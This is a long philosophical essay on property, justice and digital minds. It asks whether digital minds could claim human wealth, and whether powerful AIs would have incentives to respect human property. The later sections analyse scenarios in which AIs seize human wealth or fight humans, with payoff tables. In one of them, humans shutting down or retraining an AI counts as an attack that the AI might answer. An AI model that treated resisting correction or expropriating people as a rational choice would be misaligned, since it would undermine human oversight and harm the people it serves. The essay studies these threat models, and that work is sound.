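The claim that rules determine holdings is strongest for the wealth that digital minds would create. Somebody has to decide whether a digital mind's output belongs to the company that trained it, the customer who runs it, or the mind itself. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, their later list of very tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that the law might have to restrict a digital mind from selling the valuable know-how it embodies, because otherwise there might be too little reason to invest in training one. A developer's whole fortune could depend on that restriction. They also point out that the overwhelming majority of future resources are in outer space, where existing property arrangements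 offer no stable framework. Where no law has assigned those resources to anyone, new rules would not take them away from an existing owner.

The claim that property is a legal convention is weaker for a house that somebody lives in or the vegetables in her garden. If a hermit owns his hut without any law, a statute that gave it to a data center would take something from him. So the claim covers most wealth by value, but probably not all of it.

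The claim about just rules has a different weakness. The philosopher Lovett remarks that a theory like this is all one needs in an ideal world, but legislatures work in a world where people have spent decades making plans under rules that were less than just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Justice* distinguishes a conservative side of justice, which honors the expectations people have acquired under existing law, from an ideal side, which asks what they ought to have. Rawls tried to respect both, writing that under his principles there would be "no unannounced and unpredictable interferences" with what citizens expect and acquire. But the encyclopedia points out that he didn't directly address whether people should be compensated when changed circumstances require new laws.

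The arrival of digital minds would change circumstances about as much as one can imagine. Humans who lose under the new rules could therefore have a claim to notice or a gradual transition, even if those rules are just. This claim is about how to change the rules, and it doesn't show that the old ones were a permanent baseline.

### Who can demand a justification

Moral status alone doesn't put a being within the scope of justice in the sense the argument requires. A dog has moral status, so a law that permits cruelty to dogs is wrong, but nobody thinks inheritance law has to be acceptable to dogs. The argument therefore needs a further reason why property rules must be acceptable to a digital mind.

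Rawls thought that two moral powers make someone a full member of society. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, roughly an idea of what makes a life worth living. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a machine could have both powers without being sentient, meaning without having any experiences that feel good or bad. They imagine a machine that already has both powers and then becomes about as sentient as a shrimp. Its ability to cooperate fairly is the same as before, so they find it hard to believe that the change could lift it from the standing of a chair to that of a citizen. They also think that a liberal state has no business inspecting anyone's inner life before granting them rights. (Lazar had earlier defended the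 opposite response, which was to reject Rawls's account because it lets such machines in.)

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think present AI systems have the two powers, and they expect that a system would have them only if someone deliberately designed it to. They also doubt that a mind running for only a few minutes could qualify, since both powers involve conduct over a life.

Therefore, the minds that would gain most from a transfer may not be the ones that can demand a justification of property law. The table compares three imaginary minds under three views of who counts.

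| | Simple mind in constant bliss | Planner with no feelings | Mind much like a human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarianism** | Counts | Counts only if unfelt goals matter | Counts |
| **Rawls's two moral powers** | Doesn't count as a citizen | Counts, according to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar | Counts |
| **Shared membership in a state** | Probably doesn't count | May count | Counts if it lives under that state's law |

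A super-beneficiary could be the simple mind in constant bliss. Someone could then accept everything Murphy and Nagel believe about property and still deny that justice gives this mind any share of human wealth. We might owe it kind treatment, as we do a dog. The planner, by contrast, could object to an unfair rule with good arguments, yet no rule would make anything feel better or worse to it. Many people will refuse to give up heat or food for such a machine, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about this.

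Nagel applies distributive justice more narrowly than many followers of Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) lists him among those who think Rawls's distributive principles serve to justify a territorial state's coercion. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Nagel tied socioeconomic justice to membership in a state whose citizens are subject to its laws and also, in a sense, their joint authors. He thought people outside that state have a claim to relief from extreme suffering, but not to an equal share.

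Digital minds fit awkwardly into this picture. A company could move one from a server in Germany to a server in Iceland overnight, and it would be strange if a claim to German tax revenue appeared or vanished with the move. A state must justify its laws even to minds that can't vote, because otherwise it could escape its duties to any group by disenfranchising it. A hardware owner might object that a mind with no vote is not an author of the law, but the law still constrains that mind, and does so about as completely as a law can when it treats the mind as somebody's property.

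Shulman and Bostrom consider two further ways to give humans priority. Some contractarian theories, which base justice on terms the parties would agree to, might give humans a very large share while humans are much more powerful than digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom worry that weighting claims by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right", and the same theories would favor digital minds if the balance of power shifted. Alternatively, communities might be entitled to favor their own members, as states do when they give more to poor citizens than to poorer foreigners. But a digital mind that has spent years as a town's administrator may have closer ties to the town than a human on another continent has. They add that people once used similar arguments to defend the oppression of other humans.

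So whether digital minds fall within the scope of justice depends on both what the minds are like and which theory of justice is right. Subjective experience would be enough to include them for a utilitarian, but not for Rawls. According to *Digital Minds*, a guide to the subject, most of the experts in one survey gave at least even odds that AI systems with subjective experience could emerge by 2050.

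### Why the argument transfers nothing

If the premises hold, humans can't defeat a rule that favors digital minds just by pointing out that they own the wealth. But removing that objection gives no reason to adopt the rule. The same reasoning would show that a rule favoring landlords, or any arbitrarily chosen group, is not in itself a taking, and nobody would conclude from this that we should enact it.

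A reason to rewrite the rules in favor of digital minds has to come from a theory of justice, and different theories would pay different minds and tax different humans. Utilitarians would give money to whoever gains most from it. Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group, might favor digital minds that their operators delete after an hour, or humans who have lost their jobs. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* argues that developers have duties of support toward the minds they create, as parents do toward children. That would be a reason to tax developers, but not people who never created a digital mind. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that society may owe some AIs compensation, either for restrictions it imposed on them for public safety or for the great benefits they conferred. Such compensation would be limited, whereas utilitarian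 transfers would continue for as long as digital minds could make better use of the money.

Conventionalism also doesn't give digital minds a prior claim to what they produce. Locke's theory might, because if digital minds own themselves and their labor, much of what they make could be theirs. The humans now holding it would then be like people who received stolen goods. A human who opposes taxes on Lockean grounds would therefore have to argue either that digital minds are not persons or that they agreed to their terms of work.

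Conventionalists reject the digital mind's claim for the same reason they reject the human's. A mind's wage depends on legal rules, especially those about copying. Shulman and Bostrom note that if people keep making digital minds as long as it is profitable, wages could fall to the cost of running one. If a mind's work is worth 10 a year to a customer and its hardware costs 0.1 a year, its wage would fall toward 0.1 with unlimited copying, but might stay close to 10 if the law strictly limited copies. Neither figure is what the mind earns apart from law. The law would also have to decide whether the mind could own anything. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a proposal by Salib and Goldstein to let AIs own property.

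### A tax on growth and a levy on savings

Two invented cases show how much depends on the baseline. In the growth case, humans hold 1,000 in wealth, and the work of digital minds would raise that to 100,000 under present rules. The legislature taxes the gain of 99,000 at 30% and spends the 29,700 on the minds, so humans end up with 70,300. In the levy case, there is no growth, and the legislature takes 90% of the humans' 1,000, leaving them with 100.

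| Baseline | Growth case | Levy case |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings before the tax or levy | 29,700 less | 900 less |
| Holdings at the start | 69,300 more | 900 less |
| Life with no property law (say, 10) | 70,290 more | 90 more |
| What just rules would leave humans | Depends on the theory | Depends on the theory |

In the growth case, the loss measured from pre-tax holdings is about thirty times everything humans used to own, but a small change in the law would eliminate it. If digital minds had received 30% of the gain as wages from the beginning, human owners would have recorded a gain of 69,300 and paid no tax. Humans would hold 70,300 and the minds 29,700, the same as under the tax. An owner who complains of losing 29,700 is relying on the disputed assumption that everything a digital mind produces should first belong to the owner of the hardware.

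That doesn't make the tax fair. If just rules would leave humans with 80,000, the legislature has wronged them by leaving them 9,700 short, but if the just amount is 50,000, they still have 20,300 more than their share.

Totals for "humans" also leave out how wealth is divided among them. In a group of ten people, for example, one might own 910 and the chips, while the other nine own 10 each and live on their wages. If digital minds then take over the work, the first person has 70,210 after the tax, and the others have their original 10 each and no wages. The group's total wealth has grown about seventyfold, but nine of its ten members are worse off. Those nine would be competing with digital minds for the tax revenue. Since the wealth was never theirs, their strong case for being paid first rests on need.

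In the levy case every baseline except life without property law shows a loss of 900, or could show a large one. A conventionalist can't object that the 900 belonged to humans before there were any laws. She can object in several other ways. Nearly any plausible theory of justice would condemn rules that leave people with a tenth of their savings, unless the need is desperate. A 90% rate probably exceeds what Wendt thinks a tax may take. The levy also upsets plans that people made around wealth they already had, whereas hardly anyone can have built a life around a hundredfold gain that hadn't happened yet. (If the legislature had promised investors an untaxed gain to get the chips built, their complaint in the growth case would be much better.)

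The reasons for paying digital minds are also weaker in the levy case. Wealth hasn't grown, so the minds can't claim a share of growth they contributed to, and developers' duties would justify charging only developers. The remaining reasons are the minds' need and their efficiency at producing well-being. A need could be serious enough to justify the levy. If one man owned the entire 1,000 and would be comfortable on 100, and the levy saved a million minds from deletion, many people who believe in natural property rights would accept it too, though they might think he was owed something afterward. Like most theories of property, conventionalism doesn't rule out the levy in all possible circumstances.

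### A basic income for minds that can multiply

Many people have proposed a universal basic income as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds have at least as strong a claim to that income as humans do, and can reproduce quickly, they could soon exhaust the budget.

Suppose a tax raises 29,700 every year. Ten humans need 20 a year each to live, and 990 digital minds need 0.1 each. Split equally among these 1,000 claimants, the tax pays a yearly stipend of 29.70, which is enough for everybody. If the digital minds then double in number every month, the stipend is too small for a human after one month and too small even for a digital mind after nine. Paying claimants according to how much they would benefit from the money would be no better for humans, because the 0.1 that runs a digital mind for a year would support a human for less than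 two days.

The blog post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that fairness doesn't require equal stipends. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. By the same reasoning, a government could pay humans 20 and digital minds 0.1 because humans cost more to keep alive.

This is a good reply to the worry about equal stipends, but it only helps for a while. Supporting the humans would cost 200 a year, leaving 29,500, which is enough for 295,000 digital minds. At the same rate of doubling, the digital minds would exceed that number by the ninth month. After that, some humans or digital minds would have to go without, and unequal needs would no longer help the humans, since the money for one human could keep 200 digital minds running. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a government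 would have to favor humans over minds with equal status and greater need, restrict the reproduction of digital minds, or do some of both.

Bostrom and Shulman test such restrictions against two principles. The Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination holds that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination holds the same for beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Both principles protect digital minds less than their names suggest. The blog post points out that someone who thinks only biological brains are conscious can accept the substrate principle and still deny digital minds moral status. Equal status also doesn't always mean equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a life-saving treatment that should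 perhaps go to a younger patient over an older one with the same moral status.

The principles require us to accept a restriction on digital minds only if we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, governments would surely regulate the machine. They might issue permits under a quota, or require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to support the child. In the example above, a bond of 5 would pay to run a digital mind for fifty years.

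When a legislature sets a pension, it can take the number of old people more or less as given. It can't do this for digital minds that people can copy at will, because the benefit affects how many there are. An operator who can collect a stipend of 29.70 for a mind that costs 0.1 to run will keep making copies until the stipend falls to 0.1. The number of claimants therefore depends partly on the rules, just as the size of a pre-tax income does. A principle such as "equal shares for everyone who exists" doesn't determine how large each share is until the law settles how many minds may exist, and somebody has to defend that decision on other grounds.

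Voting raises the same difficulty. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, a rule of one vote per AI instance would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt there is any clear answer to how many persons a system contains if it can split and merge at will. Partly for this reason, they reject simply extending existing principles of justice to artificial persons and call for new ones.

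It may help to count copies differently for different purposes. A thousand copies of one mind could share one vote, and perhaps one patent, but if each can suffer, each needs its own protection against suffering. A copy also keeps its moral status even if someone made it illegally. Depriving it of computing power to deter other operators would punish the victim for the operator's offense, which is a reason to prefer bonds that operators pay in advance over penalties that fall on the copies.

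### Three ways to divide a very large fortune

Shulman and Bostrom think that humans and digital minds could both do extremely well if neither side insisted on everything. They compare three policies:

- **A:** humans get 100% of resources.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99%, and humans get 0.01%.

A utilitarian who adds up everybody's well-being would consider C about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human point of view, they suggest, C may be more than 90% as good as A, because digital minds would make the world much richer. Making C more likely and A and B less likely therefore seems attractive before anyone knows which side will prevail. A person unsure which moral theory is correct has a similar reason to prefer C.

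The blog post objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain where the 90% comes from. Presumably they assume that extra wealth adds little once everyone is rich. But Bostrom suggested in an earlier paper that people in such a world might discover new, very expensive ways of living well.

How good C is for humans depends on how much wealth grows. In the growth case, the total is 100,000 and humans get 0.01% of it, or 10, which is 99% less than they started with. Wealth has to grow 10,000-fold before C leaves them with their original 1,000. Beyond that, the result depends on how quickly extra wealth adds less to welfare, which we can measure by comparing how much A and C each add to people's present welfare. If welfare is −1/*y*, where *y* is wealth, C is 90% as good as A once humans have about ten times their present wealth, which takes 100,000-fold growth. If welfare rises with the logarithm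 of wealth, reaching 90% takes 10^40-fold growth. The 90% figure is therefore believable if people's wants are close to having a ceiling, and wildly optimistic otherwise.

Bostrom and Shulman later proposed three minimum shares for humans, and thought the case for each weaker than for the one before:

- Everybody gets access to at least a fantastically good life.
- Everybody gets at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. For eight billion people, that comes to about 0.0008% of the total.
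- Existing humanity controls a significant fraction of all accessible resources and wealth, such as 10%.

The last of these is a thousand times what humans would get under C, and neither figure is based on what humans own today.

In their 2020 paper, Shulman and Bostrom defend keeping human property rights as a compromise. They write that this could be a wise way to respect moral uncertainty and avoid conflict, whether or not the best moral theory would recommend it. They compare it to the common view that societies may protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They think the case would be stronger if digital minds also favored the arrangement. But developers might design them to favor it, in which case their approval may not count for much. Bostrom and Shulman later conceded that engineered consent doesn't reliably protect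 an AI's interests.

A conventionalist can consistently accept this defense, because it's an argument for writing a rule that protects human wealth. But humans who hold their wealth under a compromise can't reject a less generous one by saying that the wealth was theirs all along. They have to show that the new terms are unfair, or that reopening the old ones would be dangerous.

### A floor for humans

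The purposes of property give humans firmer but more limited protection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership*, philosophers have often argued that property exists to let people live as free and responsible agents. If so, a system that leaves some people with no secure control over anything has failed them, however well it serves others.

This purpose supports a fixed amount of control, not a share of the total. Suppose a person without wages needs holdings of 50 to live without asking anyone's permission. Ten people then need 500, but the 90% levy leaves them with 100, which is too little to bring everyone up to the floor however they divide it. The growth case leaves 70,300, which is plenty in total, but nine of the ten people have only 10 each. The floor gives each of them a claim to another 40, even though they have paid no tax. That would cost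 360, or about 1.2% of the revenue from the tax on growth. The rest could still go to digital minds.

We would have to define the floor by what it buys. If digital minds bid up the price of energy and land tenfold, holdings of 50 would buy only as much of either as 5 does now. The floor also has to stay secure for a human lifetime. Bostrom and Shulman worry that wars and expropriations could be as frequent as in the past, but on a digital timescale. If a society expropriates its owners once a century and its history speeds up a thousandfold, a human would face expropriation about every five weeks.

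Comfort doesn't replace this kind of control. Machines might house and feed a woman in luxury for life while she owned nothing and couldn't refuse anything. She might well have the "fantastically good life" that Bostrom and Shulman propose as a minimum, but she wouldn't be independent.

The same reasoning applies to any being that makes plans, so the floor isn't only for humans. A digital mind capable of living independently would also need secure control over something, beginning with the hardware it runs on. But a company normally owns that hardware, whereas nobody else owns a human's body. If claims over one's own body exist prior to law, perhaps a digital mind's claim against deletion or tampering does too. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating such software can be tantamount to kidnapping. A claim of this kind would restrict what the company may do with its chips, but it wouldn't entitle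 the mind to any of the company's money.

### What "legitimately held" can still mean

Someone who argues that digital minds have no claim on "legitimately held human wealth" could mean wealth that humans hold under current law. Most human wealth is held this way, and its legal status is enough to condemn a thief, a corrupt official, or an AI agent that empties somebody's bank account. But that status can't show that a legislature would be wrong to change the law.

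The argument for rewriting the rules could be that humans are entitled to no more than a just system of tax and property rules would leave them. If so, a legislature would be obliged to act on it. But showing this requires a theory of justice and a view of which digital minds it covers, and each could change the amount humans may keep by a factor of a thousand.

A more modest meaning is that humans have reasonably planned their lives around the wealth. This is a much stronger reason to protect people's existing savings than to protect profits that digital minds have yet to make. It can justify notice, a gradual transition, and sometimes compensation, but it weakens as people adjust and new generations grow up under different rules.

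The phrase could also refer to what humans need to live independently. A claim to those things is the hardest for a legislature to override, and digital minds that can live independently may have a similar claim. The human claim covers a small part of what rich people own and more than many poor people have.

Finally, some things, like the hermit's hut, would belong to someone even if no law made it so. A believer in natural rights can try to extend this claim to large fortunes, if they were justly acquired and transferred.

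## Whether AIs would have reason to respect human property

Whether human property would be safe from powerful AIs is a separate question from whether humans are entitled to it. An AI could empty the bank account of someone with a perfect moral title to the money, and it might leave alone a fortune whose owner had no moral claim to it, because taking it would leave the AI worse off. The safety of property depends on incentives, so it would be the same with an AI that had no feelings as with a digital mind that had moral status, provided they acted alike. Recent writers on AI have approached the question much as Hume approached property among humans, by asking what would lead each party to a convention to keep following it.

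### What AIs can own now

AIs now have almost no part in the convention of property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes AI systems as having neither rights nor duties under current law. They are the property of the companies that make them, which may copy, alter or delete them at will. If an AI made a deal with a customer, no court would enforce it, and the AI's owner could keep whatever the customer paid.

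Some American states have moved to keep AIs from gaining legal personhood or owning property. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals and inanimate objects, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid them to own property. An AI without personhood can still manage a company's assets, but the company owns them, and the people who control the company can dismiss the AI.

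### Why AIs might fear being next

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs with no legal standing have nothing to lose by rebelling. He would let AIs with stable goals earn wages, refuse work and own things such as land and shares. His argument for why this would protect humans goes roughly like this:

1. People and AIs work and invest more when they can count on keeping what they get.
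2. They can count on it because secure property is a *focal point*, an arrangement that everyone keeps to because everyone expects the others to.
3. If one group takes everything another group owns, the remaining owners learn that they could be next.
4. They then work and invest less, so even the group that did the taking finds less to buy.
5. AIs that owned property would bear these costs too.
6. So they would have a reason to leave human property alone, even if humans no longer did any useful work.

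Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because taking everything Alaskans own would destroy everyone's trust in property.

He cites Soviet Russia as evidence, where the Bolsheviks nationalized industry, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade between 1918 and 1921. In AXRP's *48*, a podcast interview about his proposal, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war was under way, so expropriation can't account for the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, whereas the humans in his scenario live off their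 investments.

A closer precedent might be Japan after the Second World War. The government made landlords sell most of their rented land to their tenants, for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless. Other Japanese owners kept investing, and the economy grew quickly for decades. So owners don't always conclude from a seizure that they are next. Their reaction depends on whether they see it as a threat to owners in general or as a limited measure against a group they don't belong to.

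Assadi's own proposal requires a limited measure of this kind. If AIs owned themselves, their current owners would lose some of the most valuable property in the world. He must hope that owners of other property would react as property owners of the time did to the abolition of slavery, which ended one kind of property without discrediting the rest.

### How much risk would deter a seizure

A simple calculation shows when the fear of being next would be enough. Suppose AIs together own *a* and humans own *h*. If the AIs respect human property, they keep *a*. If they seize it, they have *a* + *h*, but they also add a probability *q* that they will later lose everything in the same way. On average they end up with (1 − *q*)(*a* + *h*), so leaving humans alone is the better choice when

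*q* > *h* / (*a* + *h*).

The right-hand side is the human share of all wealth. An added risk of just over 1% is enough to deter a seizure if humans own 1% of everything, but the added risk must exceed 90% if they own 90%. If AIs own nothing, as Assadi thinks is the case under present law, no added risk can deter them. The calculation leaves out the cost of fighting and the fall in output, which would both make a seizure less attractive.

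Alaska is a favorable example because it has well under 1% of American wealth. Humans own practically everything today, so AIs' incentive to respect human property would be weakest at the beginning and grow as AIs acquired property. It would do little to protect humans who want to keep 99% of a vastly richer economy. The much smaller minimum shares that Bostrom and Shulman proposed would be easier to defend.

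The formula also assumes that AIs act together. Suppose ten groups, nine of AIs and one of humans, own 10 each. If the AIs jointly seize the humans' 10, they lose on average when the risk is above 10%. But one AI group that took all 10 for itself would double its wealth, so only a risk above 50% would deter it. The other eight AI groups would share the risk but not the gain, so they would have good reason to stop it. Assadi suggests that AIs might police one another for this reason.

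Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, worried that each AI might have only a 0.5% chance of expropriating someone, but once one had done it, the others would have less reason to hold back. If there were 200 such AIs and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would start is about 63%. The argument depends on there being many AIs, so that none can dominate, but a larger number also makes it more likely that one will break the convention.

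### Owners who do nothing useful

Filan's main objection was that AIs could distinguish owners who do useful work from owners who don't, and could then expropriate humans without making any working AI feel less secure.

Assadi answered that AIs that are useful today will later become obsolete. He imagined three grades of AI, with the weakest only slightly more capable than humans. If AI keeps improving, the weakest will eventually be unable to earn anything and will have to live on their savings. They would therefore be foolish to help establish a rule that anyone who isn't useful may keep no property.

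The best AIs might never expect to become obsolete, but they would still depend on weaker AIs' labor. If the best AIs expropriated humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan replied that the best AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves instead. Assadi thought that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own hardware, leaving nothing to steal. This threat might not always work. Bostrom and Shulman argue that while massacring a human population destroys a country's production, an attacker who hacks or replaces digital minds can leave the hardware intact and take over what it produces.

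Filan also pointed out that humans eat pigs without worrying that AIs will one day treat humans the same way. Assadi replied that pigs have never been party to a convention against killing, and that until recently hardly anyone had thought about what might come after humans. AIs would know from the start that more capable AIs were coming. That is a real difference, but people who think about future AI mostly still eat meat, so knowing that one could later be treated the same way may not change behavior much.

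### A single AI, or a convention among AIs

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI can do everything it needs by itself, because that AI would have no other owners to worry about. This could happen if AI-run research sped up so much that one system got far ahead of the others. He put the chance of such a speed-up at 5–10%, because he thought it would have to rely on a fixed stock of chips and on data that the AIs produced themselves.

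He also relied on how uneven AI abilities were at the start of 2026, when models could solve olympiad problems but had trouble booking flights. He inferred that AIs would have to work alongside humans for a long time and would become used to human property law. Models have improved quickly since then, so they may need to work with humans for less time than he expected. He told AXRP that the risk of something like human extinction might be 5–10% even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

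Many AIs could also act like a single AI if they could coordinate perfectly. Property solves problems that arise because owners can't read each other's intentions or bind themselves to keep their promises, and AIs without those problems wouldn't need it. Assadi doubts that AIs would escape these problems entirely. They might show each other their code, but neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AI that runs on them. They might jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one party could hide a back door in it.

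A less extreme possibility is that AIs respect each other's property and ignore ours, just as humans have elaborate agreements about land but ignore the territories that dogs mark out. Assadi replies that humans, unlike dogs and ants, can understand offers and keep bargains. Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he may never understand the contracts and software it uses. Assadi also thinks that conflicts could form along many divisions besides the one between AIs and humans, and that denying AIs rights would make that division much more prominent.

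The same courts protect the ice cream seller and Amazon. The Cherokees are a more worrying case. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted its farming methods, yet in the 1830s the government forced them off their land. Assadi considers this irrational as well as unjust, because other tribes then had no reason to trust American promises, which made later wars costlier. But Georgia gave Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery, and those citizens don't seem to have feared for their own titles. A society can evidently keep property very secure for its members while taking it from people it regards as outsiders, so humans would need AIs to regard them as members.

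### Titles after a change of power

Some people expect shares in today's AI companies to be worth whole galaxies one day. Skeptics find this absurd, because a share is an entry in a database that matters only as long as somebody powerful enforces it. If a chief executive had an AI that obeyed only him, he could ignore a board vote to dismiss him. An AI that answered to nobody could ignore the shareholders too, or persuade them to sign everything away.

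The skeptics add that even a benevolent AI would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it took over. Unlike the point about enforcement, which would hold even if every title were just, this objection concerns what the AI would think fair, so it depends on whether human holdings have any moral standing.

One reply is that the new order could develop from the existing one. If companies succeed in training AIs to follow published rules, those rules will probably require them to obey the law. An executive who wanted the AIs to be loyal to him instead would have to deceive or recruit his own safety staff, and the officials and investors who could stop him have property of their own to protect. Money might then keep its value because nobody had the time or the power to abolish it. This is plausible, but it assumes that the training works, and Assadi's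 argument is meant to help in cases where it fails.

Another reply is that the few people in control of a very powerful AI would need some way to divide what it produced, and existing shareholdings already provide one. But they could just as easily divide everything equally among themselves and leave out shareholders outside the group.

Some forms of property also don't need a state to enforce them. The biologist John Maynard Smith modeled contests between animals over something worth *V*, in which the loser of a fight suffers harm *C*. A custom in which owners fight and intruders retreat is stable if *V* is less than *C*. This explains how animals can keep territories without records or police, but it also confirms the skeptics' point about power. If an AI could defeat humans with almost no harm to itself, *C* would be close to zero and the custom would collapse. The AI would then have reason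 to hold back only because of other AIs, as Assadi thinks, or because it wanted something from humans.

### From one conflict to many trades

Salib and Goldstein think AIs would want to trade with humans. They start from a conflict that happens only once, because the winner permanently disables the other side. In each cell below, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans' payoff.

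| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, like neighbors who meet only once and would gain a lot from raiding each other. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither attacked. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it to have different goals, which its owner may lawfully do at any time.

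Giving AIs a right not to be deleted would be a remedy only if humans had enough to transfer to them. Humans could still make the AI work for them but would have to treat it better, so that it got 1,500 by obeying and they got 3,500. The AI would then prefer obeying to fighting. But the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving it alone, so the total must exceed 4,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that amount could satisfy both. An AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise that lowered their own payoff.

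Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, since no court would survive to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for time on someone's computers. If each side gained 3 units from such a deal, 1,667 deals would give each side 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

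| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI keeps trading** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so peace depends on each side expecting the other to trade. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights for AIs would help create that expectation.

Their claim that discounting future gains would only mean more trades were needed isn't always true. If there is a chance *d* of another trade after each one, trading is worth 3/(1 − *d*) on average, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With a 1% chance that each trade is the last, trading is worth only 300, and increasing the number of possible trades can't raise that. The model therefore works only if trade is very likely to continue or the gains grow.

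The argument also requires humans to have something to sell. They could sell resources for a while, but eventually only their labor would be left. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can pay to hire someone worse at a job than you are. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she hires a slower accountant for $300. Likewise, an AI short of chips might hire humans to look after its servers and use its own chips for something more valuable. But if the AI were short of energy, which humans also need to live, it would do better to cut off their supply. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument would then fail.

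| | Assadi | Salib and Goldstein |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason to leave humans alone** | Other owners would feel less secure | Trade with humans is worth more than a seizure |
| **Needs many AIs?** | Yes | No |
| **Needs useful human labor?** | No | Yes, in the long run |

Each argument can therefore apply where the other fails. AIs might still worry about their own property titles if human labor became worthless, and a single dominant AI might still want human workers. Neither argument gives a dominant AI reason to respect human property if it needs nothing from anyone else.

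### Peace on worse terms

Humans and AIs could avoid a war and humans could still lose some of their property. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect to get 40% of the original resources, on average, by fighting, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

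If the AI has a 99% chance of winning, it can expect 79.2% of the total from a war and humans can expect 0.8%. A peaceful split is still possible, but humans who started with half of the total would have to give up well over half of their share. Gains from future trade would improve their position but wouldn't guarantee that they keep their original holdings. Assadi also accepts that partial expropriation is sometimes economically rational, and expects some to happen.

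Bostrom and Shulman worry about expropriations at digital speed, which would make this more serious. If history ran a thousand times faster, 80 years of human life would contain 80,000 years' worth of events. To have a 90% chance of keeping her property throughout, a person would need a system that failed only about once in 760,000 years' worth of events. No human convention has lasted nearly that long. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections", which is far more than a general reluctance to steal.

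### Taxes that leave the convention intact

An incentive to respect property does not determine how heavily a government may tax it. Assadi describes property as extremely secure in the Nordic countries, which have some of the highest taxes in the world. Owners there can evidently tell a general tax from a seizure. His argument therefore gives humans a reason to want stable holdings without assuming that anyone has a claim to pre-tax income. The convention of property protects what owners expect to keep under the rules, including the tax rules, whether or not they deserve it.

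A tax on the growth that digital minds produce, announced in advance and applied to every owner, would not necessarily make anyone fear for what they already have. A sudden 90% levy on human savings probably would, because an AI with savings could imagine the same thing happening to it. People who think justice requires large transfers to digital minds therefore have a practical reason to prefer the tax on growth.

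Salib and Goldstein note that a government could make AIs' property rights worthless by taxing AIs too heavily. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants who can't vote seldom face such taxes, because their host countries would lose the benefits of trade. Taxing AIs this heavily would raise money at first, but it would also take away their stake in the system.

None of this would stop AIs with political influence from obtaining human wealth through ordinary legislation. If they could get a general wealth tax passed and spend the proceeds on themselves, they would gain without much alarming other owners. Humans could still object that the tax was unfair, but would need a theory of justice to show it. The argument from incentives would not protect humans from an AI powerful enough to do without both human labor and other owners, however good the humans' moral claims were.
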